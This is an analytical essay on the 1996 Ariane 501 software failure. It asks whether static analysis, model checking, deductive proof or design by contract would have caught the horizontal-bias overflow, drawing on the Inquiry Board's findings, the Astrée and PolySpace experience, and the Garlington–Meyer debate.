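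An overall range also leaves out how values change over time, which matters for Ariane 5. The range [0, 150] allows v to be 150 at every step, but a rocket gains speed gradually. If v rises evenly from 0 and reaches 150 only at step 400, the total is 30,075, which fits into 16 bits, so the toy program would not overflow and the alarm would be false. To clear it, the user would have to supply a separate range for each step, which amounts to supplying the trajectory itself. An alarm based on an overall range is therefore a reason to look at the flight data, not proof that the rocket will fail. On flight 501, BH did exceed the limit.

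BH was also a floating-point number, and computers round the result of each floating-point operation. In an example from the École Normale Supérieure, a program adds 10²¹ to a very large number, subtracts 10²¹ from the same number, and takes the difference of the two results. Algebra gives 2 × 10²¹, but the program prints 0 because rounding removes both changes. To allow for this, a sound analyser rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. Relational regions such as octagons need more work because their rules rely on algebra that rounding breaks. Miné's *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* adapts them to floating-point numbers and cites the loss of Ariane 5 as evidence of the damage run-time errors can cause.

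### Model checking the same loop

A model checker would visit the program's states one by one. If v takes only whole numbers, a state of the toy program consists of the values of step and total. With the Ariane 5 range, total can take 150k + 1 different values after k steps, which adds up to about 12 million states, few enough for a computer to visit them all. The checker would find an overflow and could print the path that leads to it, for example 219 steps of 150 units each. An engineer can compare such a path with a planned flight, which is harder to do with the interval [0, 60,000]. With the Ariane 4 range, the checker would visit about 2.4 million states and find no overflow. It raises no false alarm with either range, because each state records step and total together.

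If no range is given for v, the modeller has to choose one, because a checker of this kind needs a finite set of inputs. If the modeller uses the full capacity of the register, the checker finds an overflow after two steps, with inputs of 32,767 and 1. If the modeller enters the Ariane 4 limit because it is the documented one, the checker finds no overflow.

Some tools use bounded model checking, which explores executions only up to a fixed depth. Cousot does not count it as proof because it can miss errors that occur later. In the toy program, a search of the first 200 steps finds no error even with the Ariane 5 range, because the total reaches at most 30,000. The overflow on flight 501 also came late, more than half a minute into the flight.

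Counting states in this way depends on whole numbers. BH had 64 bits and the SRI had many other variables, so somebody would have to simplify the program into a manageable model. Blanchet and colleagues decided against this for their flight-control software because they judged that writing a faithful model could take longer than writing the code had, and that checking a hand-made model makes it easy to miss errors in the program itself. For example, a modeller interested in navigation might represent BH as an ordinary number and leave out its conversion to 16 bits as a technical detail. The checker would then find no overflow on any trajectory, because the model would not contain the operation that failed.

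### Proof with a precondition

Deductive proof can work without a figure for the range, because its rules can derive the precondition from the desired result. For an assignment, the rule works backwards. If a condition on X is to hold after the program sets X to some expression, the same condition must hold beforehand with the expression in place of X. Applied to the Ada statement, with the aim that the conversion succeeds, this kind of reasoning gives the precondition

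−32,768 ≤ BH / `C_M_LSB_BH` ≤ 32,767

and no trajectory data go into it. For the toy program, the prover can carry the condition back through all 400 additions. What remains is a condition on the inputs alone:

−32,768 ≤ v₁ + v₂ + … + v₄₀₀ ≤ 32,767

The conversion fails exactly when the inputs violate this condition. The gradual flight that the interval analysis flagged has a total of 30,075 and satisfies the condition, so its conversion succeeds.

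A sum of 400 terms is awkward to check against a flight plan, so an engineer might prefer to limit each input v to between 0 and B. The proof then needs an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. The invariant here is total ≤ B × step, which is the inequality from the polyhedra with B in place of 30. It holds at the start because both sides are 0. Each pass adds at most B to the left side and exactly B to the right, so it continues to hold. When the loop ends, step is 400, so total is at most 400B. The conversion is safe if 400B ≤ 32,767, which makes the largest acceptable B about 81.9.

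Both earlier answers follow from this figure, since 30 is below the limit and 150 is above it. The Board wanted the specification of every mission-critical device to state this kind of restriction. The user of an interval analyser could also find the limit by repeating the unrolled analysis with different ranges until the alarm appears, but would have to think of doing so.

Proof takes human labour because people usually have to supply the invariants, which is easy for a three-line loop but hard for a navigation program. Miné considers writing such annotations by hand impractical for large programs. Blanchet and colleagues add that after a change to the program, repairing the proof can take considerable work, whereas their analyser needs only minimal adaptation between programs in the same family.

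Somebody also has to check the precondition. The SRI's inputs came from accelerometers and gyroscopes, not from another program that could guarantee a limit, so only someone with Ariane 5's flight data could have said whether v would exceed B.

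## What did the analyses made after the accident find?

After the Ariane 501 accident in June 1996, the Inquiry Board asked for a review of all flight software. According to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, it also wanted trajectory data included in specifications and test requirements, and a team to prepare stricter rules for qualifying software. In a 1996 press report, Furniss put the possible cost of the new measures at up to $320 million and expected the next flight well into 1997. That sum covers testing and management changes as well as work on code, so it doesn't show what any single analysis cost.

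### A prototype from INRIA

Static analysis reached Ariane through INRIA, where Le Lann worked and which had also supplied one member of the Board, Gilles Kahn. Two short accounts of how this happened disagree about the order of events. In *Verification of Control System Software*, published by the IEEE Control Systems Society, Monniaux and Miné write that a team from INRIA was commissioned after the explosion to design an analyser for such bugs. An academic analyser called IABC later became the commercial tool PolySpace. In *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation* (2009), a paper by researchers and engineers from ESA, the launcher company Astrium and several French institutes, Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues date IABC to "around 1993". They write that INRIA first built it from academic studies and then scaled it up for the Ada programs of Ariane 5.

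The order affects whether a usable method existed in time. The two accounts share an author, Antoine Miné, and they are compatible if IABC began as an academic prototype and the commission was for a version that could handle real flight software. On this reading, the Ariane project could not have bought a suitable analyser before the launch, but it could have asked for one, because Patrick and Radhia Cousot had published the theory in 1977 and a prototype existed three years before the flight. However, Bouissou and colleagues gave only an approximate date for the prototype, some sixteen years later, and a prototype that needed scaling up is weak evidence that a project working to a schedule could have relied on it.

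Both accounts agree that PolySpace Technologies, the company of Alain Deutsch and Daniel Pilaud, then turned IABC into a product, and that The MathWorks later bought the company.

### Did the analyser find the BH overflow?

Deutsch also co-wrote the paper behind most claims that static analysis found the Ariane bug. He, Lacan, Monfort, Ribal and Gonthier presented *The Software Reliability Verification Process: The Ariane 5 Example* at a space conference in Athens in May 1998. Cousot and Cousot (2001), in *Verification of Embedded Software*, cite it when they write that static analysis by abstract interpretation "caught (afterwards)" the origin of the error. They add that such analysis relies on approximation and will never catch all software errors.

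They name no tool, code version or input ranges. They also give no figures from the 1998 paper, such as the size of the programs, the number of errors and false alarms, or the cost of the work. Miné's lecture slides, *Generic and specific abstract domains for static analysis by abstract interpretation* (2013), name the tool as "Polyspace Analyzer" and date the analysis to the late 1990s, but give no source or input ranges. Neither work is a primary source, and neither establishes what the analyser examined or what information about the flight its users had given it.

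The tool's name is probably an anachronism. PolySpace Technologies' *Automatic Detection of Runtime Errors* describes the company's first three years and gives its income for 2001, which suggests that the company was founded in about 1998 or 1999. It developed its main product, PolySpace Verifier, during Daedalus, a European research project with a 1999 contract number. If the detection took place before the Athens conference, the tool was presumably IABC or a version of it adapted to Ariane.

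The missing ranges matter more because, as with the toy program, a warning about BH is informative about the new rocket only if the analysts supplied the Ariane 5 range. PolySpace Technologies advertised that its product needed "source code only", and if the analysts in the 1990s used only the source code, the analyser would have given the same warning for Ariane 4.

The analyser probably reported the fault, because any sound overflow analysis must report it unless it assumes a narrow range for velocity. The later claims therefore support the view that static analysis could have flagged the conversion, but they don't show that it gave the project any information beyond its own list of variables at risk.

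### What the analyser found elsewhere

Le Lann points out in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that the second and third flights of Ariane 5 went ahead with the alignment function switched off after lift-off. He argues that their success therefore cannot be the result of correcting that function. He was more interested in whether the rest of the flight 501 software contained fatal errors that would have caused flight 502 to fail if nobody had corrected them.

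He received only one informative answer. Others told him "it's secret", which he found understandable, but some experts said they had found errors, none of them fatal. These experts were among those who believed that inspecting the software would have prevented the accident, so they had no obvious motive to play down their findings. Their account is still second-hand evidence from unnamed people, and it doesn't include the number of errors or describe any of them.

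Le Lann concluded that software need not be bug-free, since Ariane 4 had flown very successfully for over ten years with such errors in it. This is fair for a launcher that does not change. But the conversion of BH was also non-fatal on Ariane 4, so whether an error is non-fatal depends on which flights are considered.

The most detailed public account of Polyspace's industrial use on Ariane comes from MathWorks, which sells the tool. *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability* describes how EADS Launch Vehicles, later part of Astrium, used Polyspace on 100,000 lines of Ada code. Some of the code came from subcontractors, and the company found it much harder to assess than its own. The Ariane 5 project was in the same position with the SRI. The EADS engineers had run test cases on all of the code but were not certain that they had found every error. One of them told MathWorks that they were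 most careful with errors that halt the software, the kind that stopped both SRIs.

The engineers applied the tool to individual applications and to the central software that integrates them. They distinguished operations that were certain to fail from those that would fail only under some operating conditions. BH would belong to the second group. According to MathWorks, the company estimates that repairing an error takes about one hour during development, 10 hours during integration, 100 in final validation and more than 1,000 after deployment. MathWorks does not say how many errors the tool found, how many false alarms it raised or what the analysis cost. It claims that the tool reduced development time but does not say by how much. The account is good evidence that a launcher company adopted the tool, but much weaker evidence of what the tool achieved.

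Bouissou and colleagues, some of whom worked for the same company, write more candidly that the tool was some help at the time and that Astrium still used it for all its critical software in 2009, but that it raised many false alarms on floating-point calculations. To limit them, the company had to switch off the check for floating-point overflow, which made the approach "much less interesting". Astrium also planned to use this kind of analysis on the safety software of the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), ESA's cargo spacecraft, but abandoned the plan because of the false alarms.

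It isn't clear how this would have affected the SRI. The operation that failed on flight 501 was a conversion to an integer, and a tool can check such conversions while ignoring overflow in the floating-point calculations before them. But the value of BH was itself calculated in floating point, where the tool was least precise. A first-generation analyser would probably have warned about the conversion, but it might also have warned about many safe ones.

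### Astrée and the Airbus proofs

Airbus had the same difficulty when it evaluated the existing tools. Mauborgne reports that the company had no formal specifications to prove its programs against, so it was interested in implicit ones, such as the absence of run-time errors. It expected tools that only search for bugs to be useless, since strict production rules had left very few to find. It could not hire highly educated experts to run the analysis, and it needed a tool that handled floating-point numbers correctly.

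The Daedalus project aimed to validate critical software by static analysis. Airbus, PolySpace Technologies, the German software company AbsInt and several academic groups took part. During the project, Patrick Cousot claimed that specialising an analyser for one class of programs would make it both more precise and more efficient. His group at the École Normale Supérieure began writing the analyser Astrée from scratch in late 2001.

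The developers chose a first test program from the family they wanted to analyse, one that had run for ten years without a run-time error. They could therefore assume that every alarm was due to imprecision, and refine the analyser until the alarms disappeared. The Ariane project trusted the SRI by similar reasoning, but a wrong assumption would have done less harm here. The developers would have wasted time trying to refine away an alarm caused by a real error, but the analyser would have stayed sound.

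By November 2003 Astrée could prove, without human help, that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors. According to the École Normale Supérieure, the program has 132,000 lines of C and the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. The team then extended Astrée to the A380's software, which was still in development, and Airbus put the tool into operational use at the end of 2004. The A380 first flew on 27 April 2005. Monniaux and Miné report that the analysis of its flight-control code took 14 hours and raised no false alarms. They also mention proofs for programs of more than a million lines.

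The A380 analysis came before the maiden flight, unlike the Ariane 5 analysis. These results are some evidence that a project can use such a method in time. However, they came about seven years after flight 501 and applied only to restricted C programs, without recursion or memory allocated while the program runs. Analysing the SRI's Ada program might have required another round of specialisation.

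### From 467 alarms to none

In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas describe the work from Airbus's side. The program they analysed had about 200,000 lines of C and more than 10,000 global variables, and each run of the analyser took about six hours. The first run raised 467 alarms, and 327 remained after they adjusted general settings such as the amount of loop unrolling.

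Many of these came from a single function that interpolates between entries of a table. It divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries, so the division fails if they are equal. Astrée didn't track that the two entries were always neighbours, so it also considered pairs the program never compares, including an entry and itself. In the example the engineers extracted, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1. They told the analyser to treat each position in the table as a separate case, and 11 alarms remained in the whole program.

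At least one of those warnings was real. The program added two constants, 2,147,483,648 and 942,944,305, and stored the sum in a 32-bit signed integer, which holds numbers up to 2,147,483,647. The C standard leaves the result of such a conversion to the compiler, and most compilers produce the result the programmer intended. The engineers suggested writing the first constant differently to remove the warning. A user from industry who was not an expert in the tool eventually eliminated the false alarms.

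According to the paper, somebody has to examine every alarm, because a true alarm can hide others. Suppose X lies between 0 and 10 and the program computes 1/X twice. Astrée warns only about the first division, since X must be nonzero in any execution that reaches the second. If an engineer dismisses that warning, Astrée gives no warning about the second division.

Souyris and Delmas also write that a proof of the absence of run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe." Airbus used other tools for other properties, such as a program's longest possible running time. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues wrote in 2009 that Airbus had been building formal verification into its avionics software development since 2001, under DO-178B, the standard for aircraft software.

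### Who supplied the input ranges?

At Airbus, engineers declared each input variable in a configuration file, with its minimum and maximum values, and set an upper limit on the number of times the main loop runs. Souyris and Delmas state that the resulting proof is valid provided the user enters only facts about the program's environment and hints for improving precision. The tool checks the hints but cannot check the facts.

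Bouissou and colleagues show the same division of labour in a trial on space software. In the ESA-funded study, researchers applied Astrée to the ATV safety software that the earlier tool could not handle. The flight version was in Ada, so they used C code generated from a model that engineers had made for research. The code was below Astrium's usual quality, and Astrée found several real bugs in it, including incorrect array accesses and incorrect numerical protections.

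Before getting its first results, the team wrote a library of mathematical functions and looked for the best settings for the code generator. Similar projects can reuse both. The team also defined the environment, such as the acceptable input values and the maximum running time. According to the paper, each project has to do this anew.

To remove the remaining false alarms, the team also added "known facts", statements that Astrée assumes without checking. The team justified these facts by manual analysis or with another tool, Fluctuat, which measures rounding errors. With these additions Astrée raised no false alarms, and it analysed 8,000 lines of control code in two and a half minutes and 6,000 lines of navigation code in under two. The result is impressive, but it relies on more human assumptions than the A340 proof, which needed no known facts. The team says that specialising the tool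 further would reduce the need for them.

In one of the Fluctuat analyses, the input range came from Astrium's internal documents. The analysis covered a filter that smooths the measured accelerations. The documents put the filter's inputs between −10 and 10 and its gain, the factor by which it can enlarge them, at 1.4, so the output should stay between about −14 and 14. Fluctuat computed a range from −14.07 to 14.07. This is a useful check of the filter's design against the documents, but it doesn't check whether the documented input limits are right.

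The trial also suggests how such a tool could have helped the SRI's programmers, who left BH unprotected to limit the processor's workload. In the ATV study, Astrée showed which numerical protections were necessary and proved that many others were not, so programmers could safely leave those out. For the SRI, the same method could have replaced the engineers' judgement about seven variables with a proof for each. With Ariane 4 ranges, however, it might well have confirmed their decision about BH and made it seem more reliable than it was.

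### Where the tools stand today

Most of the detailed public evidence on these tools in aerospace is more than ten years old. AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. *Using Static Analysis in Space* (Lesens, 2010) gives a space company's view of static analysis, including how it fits the European standards for critical space software. It cites the 1998 Ariane paper and a 2001 paper in which Lesens, Bozga and Mounier applied model checking to the Ariane 5 flight program. Outside aerospace, Monniaux and Miné report that the US Food and Drug Administration began an initiative in 2010 to enforce static analysis of the software in infusion pumps.

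There is little public information for 2025 and 2026. MathWorks still presents Ariane as a success story, and describes Polyspace as a final quality control for all the launcher company's Ada software, whether its own or a subcontractor's. The account is undated, but it uses the name ArianeGroup, which the company adopted in 2017, so somebody revised the text after that. It doesn't make clear whether ArianeGroup's engineers still use the tool in the same way, or what ranges they give it. Published figures, such as the number of alarms on a current launcher's software and the time engineers spend on them, would be more informative because they would allow a comparison with the Airbus results.

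## Would anyone have acted on the alarm?

The engineers who wrote the SRI software already had the warning that a static analyser would have given them. The Lions Inquiry Board found that the project had examined every operation in the unprotected code that could raise an exception, particularly conversions from floating point to integer. Operations on seven variables could fail, and the programmers protected four of the variables but not the other three, which included BH. They did not protect all seven because the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the SRI's computer, and every check takes processor time.

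For the other three variables, the engineers reasoned that each value either had a physical limit or stayed well inside the safe range. This reasoning was wrong for BH. Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to it, so it was not one programmer's oversight. A sound analyser would have reported the conversion of BH, probably along with the other six variables and many harmless operations, but the engineers would already have had a reason to dismiss the alarm.

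The Board found that people on the Ariane programme considered software correct until it was shown to be at fault. On that view, an alarm that BH might overflow is weak evidence, because it does not identify a real flight on which BH does overflow. The Board preferred that people assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods demonstrate that it is correct. Under this rule, the same alarm would have remained open until somebody demonstrated that the software was correct.

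### An argument or a number

Advocates of analysis tools can reply that, to clear the alarm on BH, an engineer would have had to enter a numerical range for the measurements behind it rather than cite "a large margin of safety", which meant looking up the Ariane 4 trajectory. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables. It also found that when the designers decided to leave BH unprotected, they had not analysed or fully understood which values it might take after lift-off.

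Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, a web version of their article, describe the same decision more favourably. They write that the analysis correctly showed an overflow could not occur on the Ariane 4 trajectory, and that engineers who have proved a condition cannot happen are entitled not to check for it. The Board also found that BH could not reach the limit on Ariane 4, but the two accounts differ on whether anyone had shown this at the time. The Board's version deserves more weight because the Board had access to the project's code and documents, while Jézéquel and Meyer relied on its report. That version implies that the engineers were right about Ariane 4 but had no calculation to support their conclusion.

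If the engineers already had a proof, an analyser given Ariane 4 ranges would only have confirmed it. If they had only an informal argument, they would have had to write down a figure to use the analyser, and somebody could later have compared that figure with Ariane 5's.

A simplified calculation shows why it is not enough to call a margin "large". Suppose that BH grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, which the Board does not claim. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and its BH passed 32,767 about 37 seconds after H0. At the same point in an Ariane 4 flight, BH would have been about a fifth of that, or 6,550. An engineer could honestly have called this a large margin, because BH could have quadrupled without overflowing, but it was too small for Ariane 5's fivefold increase.

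The sources also conflict on what the programmers did to the code. Colin O'Halloran, the Board member who examined the SRI's source and machine code, gave an interview to *Behind the Code* (2020), an online magazine for developers. According to the article, the company that wrote the software originally included a guard against values too large for 16 bits, then removed it to reduce processor load. Jézéquel and Meyer also mention that a protection was removed. The Board's published report describes only how protection was added to four variables. Both accounts could be true if the programmers started with a general check, removed it and then protected four variables individually, but neither source describes that sequence.

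The 1996 report is safer to rely on, because the interview took place 24 years after the accident and the sentence about the guard is the journalist's paraphrase. If O'Halloran's recollection is correct, the engineers were less likely to act on an alarm than the Board's account suggests, because they had already removed a working remedy for the fault and would have had to put it back. O'Halloran thinks that verification technology would help guard against such accidents, but would not rule them out because "there would still be cultural issues".

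### Would the warning have come back?

Bashar Nuseibeh, a software engineering researcher at Imperial College London, thought the engineers' decision to leave BH unprotected was correct at the time. In *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?* (1997), he explains that the requirements for robustness and a low processor load conflicted. The engineers chose the low load, and nobody reviewed the decision when the requirements changed. He therefore calls the accident a failure of risk management.

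People usually settle a question once and move on, which is a good argument for using an analyser. It can raise the same alarm each time somebody runs it, with little extra effort. An Ariane 5 engineer who had taken no part in the original decision might then have looked at the question afresh.

But whether the alarm returns depends on how the first team dealt with it. If they left the range open and explained in a comment why BH was safe, the tool would report the conversion again on the next run, and the new team would have to read the comment. If they entered the Ariane 4 range, the tool would not report it. Users of these tools normally enter ranges, as Airbus does. The old range would at least have remained in a configuration file, where a careful reader could find it.

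Someone also has to run the tool again, and the Ariane 5 project had little occasion to do so. In an online discussion (Meyer and Gillon, 2000), Meyer wrote that users of his programming language, Eiffel, are almost obliged to reuse a module through its stated conditions of use. David Gillon replied that the project had reused the whole SRI as a replaceable unit, not a software module. An engineer who installs a proven unit has no obvious reason to analyse its software.

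Eachus (1997), who worked at the Mitre Corporation, made a similar point in an earlier discussion. He compared the project to plugging the engine controller chip from a 1993 Audi into a 1997 Audi because it fits the socket. He claimed that the Ariane 4 team had properly stated the limit on BH at the SRI's boundary, as a condition on where others could use the unit, and that the Ariane 5 project cancelled the test rig because it was too expensive and behind schedule. He gave no source for either claim. The Board reported that the SRI's specification contained no such restriction, and it did not list cost or delay among the reasons for dropping the test. His statement that nobody had checked whether the unit was fit for its new role is better supported.

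### Contracts and their critics

The most detailed argument about what the Ariane engineers would have done concerns design by contract. In this method, which Meyer built into Eiffel, programmers write each routine's precondition and postcondition into the code. For the conversion of BH, Jézéquel and Meyer proposed this precondition:

```
require
  horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

They saw three uses for the precondition. The computer could check it during testing, when the error "might have been caught", or during flight, though they conceded that the workload would probably have ruled this out. Most importantly, people could read it. They argued that any competent quality team would have checked that every call satisfied its precondition, and would immediately have noticed that Ariane 5 did not.

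Garlington disputed all three. He had worked on flight-control software for fighter aircraft since 1984, and more than one of his projects had integrated an inertial reference system with the flight controls.

He began with the programmers who would have had to write the condition. They considered an overflow of BH improbable, and he thought developers mostly write conditions for events they expect. The person who made the design error might also have written the protection against it. The published precondition supports his concern. Besides taking BH as an integer, it has no lower limit, so a large negative value would satisfy it and then fail in the conversion.

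It also does not specify the units of `Maximum_bias`. In an example with invented numbers, Garlington scales horizontal biases from −25 to 25 to the full range of 16-bit integers, so an Ariane 4 maximum of 20 becomes 26,214. `Maximum_bias` should then be 25. If a programmer instead entered 32,767, the largest 16-bit integer, a bias of 100 would satisfy the condition, but the conversion would fail.

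Garlington doubted that the right people would have reviewed the condition. The SRI's supplier was not the company responsible for the whole launcher, so its reviewers might not have known enough about Ariane 5. Quality teams are often independent of the developers, which in his experience makes them better at finding lapses in process than technical faults. He also thought senior system engineers would rather read documents in English than source code.

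Jézéquel answered this last objection well. He wrote that tools can extract the contract from the code, and that engineers would have to review the contract, but not the program itself, before considering reuse of the component. But his answer assumes that engineers regard the component as software, and the Ariane 5 project did not.

Even the right reviewers would have had a lot to check. The Board wrote that the programme's reviews successfully handled "literally thousands of problems and potential failures." BH is also a calculated value, so a reviewer would have had to trace it back through every calculation behind it and then work out its range from the flight profile. This difficulty counts more against contracts than against static analysis, because an analyser traces ranges through a program automatically. The number of conditions may matter less than Garlington suggests, because the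 project's own search had reduced the list of unprotected variables to three. A reviewer could have examined three justifications closely, but would still have needed the Ariane 5 flight profile.

Garlington added that writing and analysing conditions takes time from other work that may do more for safety. Leaton (1997), an Eiffel user, replied that conditions save effort because they expose faults early. He described a condition in his own code that had revealed a missing error handler as soon as he created the object that needed it. Garlington had complained that Jézéquel and Meyer offered neither controlled studies nor experience from a comparable system, and Leaton's single anecdote provided neither. In a newsgroup post that Garlington quotes, Jézéquel called it an open question whether such conditions would work for a full mission-critical system, though he was confident that they would.

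### The condition in testing and in flight

Garlington's case against the testing argument is simpler and harder to answer. The supplier did not have the Ariane 5 trajectory, and a test with Ariane 4 data would have satisfied the condition. The prime contractor could have tested the SRI on the Ariane 5 trajectory but chose not to. If either company had tested on that trajectory, the condition would have added little, because the fault occurred in normal flight with no earlier failure and stopped the whole unit, which test engineers would hardly have missed.

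In a letter to *Computer*, the magazine that had printed the article, the software consultant Tom DeMarco wrote that almost no defence other than contracts would have been likely to catch the problem. But the Board found that a ground test would have exposed it. Meyer was more careful than DeMarco, denying that the article presented contracts as the only method that could have found the flaw.

Garlington also saw a risk in checking conditions during tests and then switching the checks off for flight. The checks take time, so the program that flies runs at a different speed from the tested one, and tests can miss timing faults. The compiler also produces different machine code with the checks off. He had documented cases in which Ada compilers produced correct code with the checks on and incorrect code with them off. Engineers could test both versions, but he considered it hard enough to test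 such a system once. Leaton replied that anyone who does not trust a compiler should not use it for safety-critical software. But a compiler that goes wrong only in one setting can seem trustworthy until somebody tests that setting.

If the condition stays active in flight, the designers must also decide what the software should do when it is violated. Garlington found this very difficult to decide for a real-time system that can neither shut down nor hand over to a human operator. On the SRI, a violated precondition would have raised an exception, and the system specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, so the two units would still have stopped at nearly the same moment. The condition would have helped only with a different rule for exceptions, such as the Board's recommendation that no sensor should stop sending its best available data.

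By August 1997 the two sides agreed on more than the tone of their posts suggests. Jézéquel acknowledged that design by contract alone is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent such an accident. He wrote that there was broad agreement that Ariane 5 was a striking example of assumptions that had been true on Ariane 4 and later became false. They still disagreed on whether Eiffel-style conditions would have been a useful and feasible way to express those assumptions.

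### Strict preconditions and Ladkin's verdict

Robert Baber's contribution is more mathematical. In *The Ariane 5 explosion as seen by a software engineer*, he distinguishes an ordinary precondition from a strict one. The formula {p} S {q} promises a result only for executions in which S comes to an end. Baber writes the conversion as y := int(x), where x is a floating-point number and y a 16-bit integer, and the aim is that y = int(x) afterwards. Working backwards, one puts int(x) in place of y in that aim and gets

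int(x) = int(x)

which is true for every x. Apart from the types of x and y, the ordinary precondition therefore sets no limit on BH. An execution that fails in the conversion never reaches the end, so it does not count against the proof.

A strict precondition also guarantees that the statement executes successfully. It adds the requirement that int(x) be a value that y can hold, which for a 16-bit integer leads to

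−32,768 ≤ x ≤ 32,767

Baber made this range slightly narrower than necessary because a conversion may round up or down, so 32,767.4 could become 32,768. A team could have produced a correct ordinary proof of the SRI's conversions and still missed the fault.

Baber complained that nobody had systematically derived such restrictions, documented them and traced them back to values calculated earlier in the program. He compared the developers with the designers of the Wasa, a ship that sank in 1628, but thought the developers had less of an excuse because the theory needed to calculate the ship's stability did not exist yet. The comparison seems unfair about deriving the restrictions, since the project had worked out which conversions could fail. But tracing the restriction on BH back through the program would have led to a limit on horizontal velocity, which somebody needed to compare with Ariane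 5's.

Ladkin reviewed all three papers in 1998. He agreed with Jézéquel and Meyer that managers were not to blame, but thought their reasoning was confused. They ruled out errors in design, implementation and testing, and concluded that the problem was one of reuse. Ladkin roughly divided a system into requirements, design and hardware. Nobody blamed the hardware, so by that division Jézéquel and Meyer should have concluded that the requirements were wrong. Instead, they proposed attaching a condition to each module, which belongs to design.

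He found Garlington's critique broadly correct. The accident resulted from a requirements error, so the best place to fix it is the requirements process, for example by testing the integrated system as well as each part against its own requirements. In support, he mentioned a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory study that attributed over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems to requirements errors. He called the study folklore, so the figure is weak evidence.

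Ladkin nevertheless ended up closer to Jézéquel and Meyer than to Garlington, though for his own reasons. He thought good practice requires programmers to document their assumptions about the range of data, and that a language can enforce this, for example by making them write "No Handler" wherever they leave a possible error unprotected. Safety reviewers would then see every such place. Ada had no such requirement, so he held the language partly responsible.

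The mark would have given the project partners no new information, because they had agreed to leave BH unprotected, but it would have helped outsiders. The Board found no reference in the source code to the justification for that decision, and wrote that the mass of documents had hidden the decision from external review, though not deliberately. Ladkin admitted that safety inspectors might still skim over the mark.

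He also said that rigorous formal verification up to the top-level requirements, together with rigorous analysis of those requirements, would have caught the error even in a program written entirely in assembly language. This is the strongest endorsement of formal verification in the exchange, but it depends on the requirements analysis as well.

### Recording the reasons

Souyris and Delmas wanted somebody at Airbus to examine every alarm, while Astrium switched off a whole category. The same analyser output could therefore have led to a careful study of BH at one company and no action at another.

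How a project is organised matters as much as the verification tool it uses. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson compared several losses and found similar failings behind them, including complacency about software, diffuse responsibility and poor flow of information. On such a project, a correct alarm can easily reach someone who does not have the trajectory data and does not know whom to ask for it.

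Several of the Board's recommendations address what happens to a warning after an engineer has answered it. R12 asks the project to give justification documents the same attention as code and to improve the technique for keeping them consistent with the code. R9 asks for reviewers from outside the project, and for reviews that consider the substance of an argument rather than check that verification was done. R4 requires the project to show the review board for each item of equipment all restrictions on that equipment's use.

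A static analyser could help put R12 into practice because each alarm refers to a particular line of code, and an engineer who dismisses one can record the reason next to it. For BH, the engineer might have written "at most 6,550 in the first 40 seconds, Ariane 4 trajectory", using the invented figure from above. An outside reviewer would then have known which flight data to ask for, whereas "large margin of safety" would have given the reviewer much less to question.

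However, R12 would probably not have been enough on its own. Nobody had changed the code for BH or the justification for leaving it unprotected, so the two still agreed on Ariane 5, and a consistency check would have found nothing wrong. But the rocket had changed, and the engineers could have discovered the problem only by comparing the justification with the new flight data. R10, which asks the project to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, would have given them that data.

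## Could any analysis have found an assumption that nobody had written down?

The trajectory data that R10 calls for describe a rocket, and neither the SRI's code nor its specification contained them. Critics of the verification claim cite this omission. A proof starts from assumptions that people supply, so they argue that no proof could have exposed an assumption that everybody took for granted.

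### The world, the specification and the requirement

In requirements engineering, the study of how to establish and write down what a system must achieve, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a precise version of this argument, published in 1997 as "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". On her website, Zave writes that when it comes to requirements, the environment is not just the most important thing but "the only thing."

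*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift to explain the idea. The customer wants the lift to come when somebody presses a button, and one can state this requirement without mentioning a computer. The computer can only switch a motor and read sensors, so the designer also needs some facts about the lift. In Jackson's example, a sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor.

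The specification requires only that the program switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. A programmer can implement it without knowing how the lift brakes. If the owner installs a heavier car that takes 12 inches to stop, the same program leaves passengers 3.75 inches above the floor, although it still meets its specification.

Zave and Jackson express the relationship as

W, S ⊢ R

where W stands for facts about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone. Jackson, who writes E instead of W, insists on this strict reading. If the step to R needs a further fact about the environment, that fact belongs in W.

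The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of definitions for students, classifies the statements by grammatical mood. W is indicative because it describes the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. S and R are optative because they describe what people want. Programmers can make S true by writing the right program, but no program can make a false statement in W true.

### The entailment on Ariane 4 and on Ariane 5

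In a simplified version for flight 501, R is that the on-board computer receives correct flight data from at least one SRI throughout the flight. S tells each SRI to calculate and send those data, to run the alignment function for the first 40 seconds of flight, and to shut down after any exception. For Ariane 4, W contains two statements:

- **Trajectory:** BH stays within the 16-bit limits while alignment is running.
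- **Failures:** at most one SRI stops during a flight.

The trajectory statement implies that the conversion of BH always succeeds, so alignment never stops an SRI. The failure statement then implies that at least one unit keeps working and sending data, so R follows.

For Ariane 5, the trajectory statement has to change to "BH passes 32,767 about 37 seconds after H0." S then implies that both SRIs shut down, so the opposite of R follows. Anyone who had both the new trajectory statement and S could have predicted the loss without a computer.

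If someone updates the trajectory in W but keeps the old failure statement, the premises contradict each other. S then implies that both SRIs stop, which the failure statement rules out. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including R, so a theorem prover could "prove" that the rocket is safe. Careful users first check that all their assumptions can be true together, and that check alone would have exposed the problem here.

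A proof that the program meets S uses neither W nor R. Jackson considers this separation an advantage, because it lets programmers work without studying lifts or rockets. But on flight 501, S required each SRI to shut down after any exception, and each did. Le Lann concluded that even if somebody had proved every module correct against the specifications at hand, the flight "would have failed the way it did."

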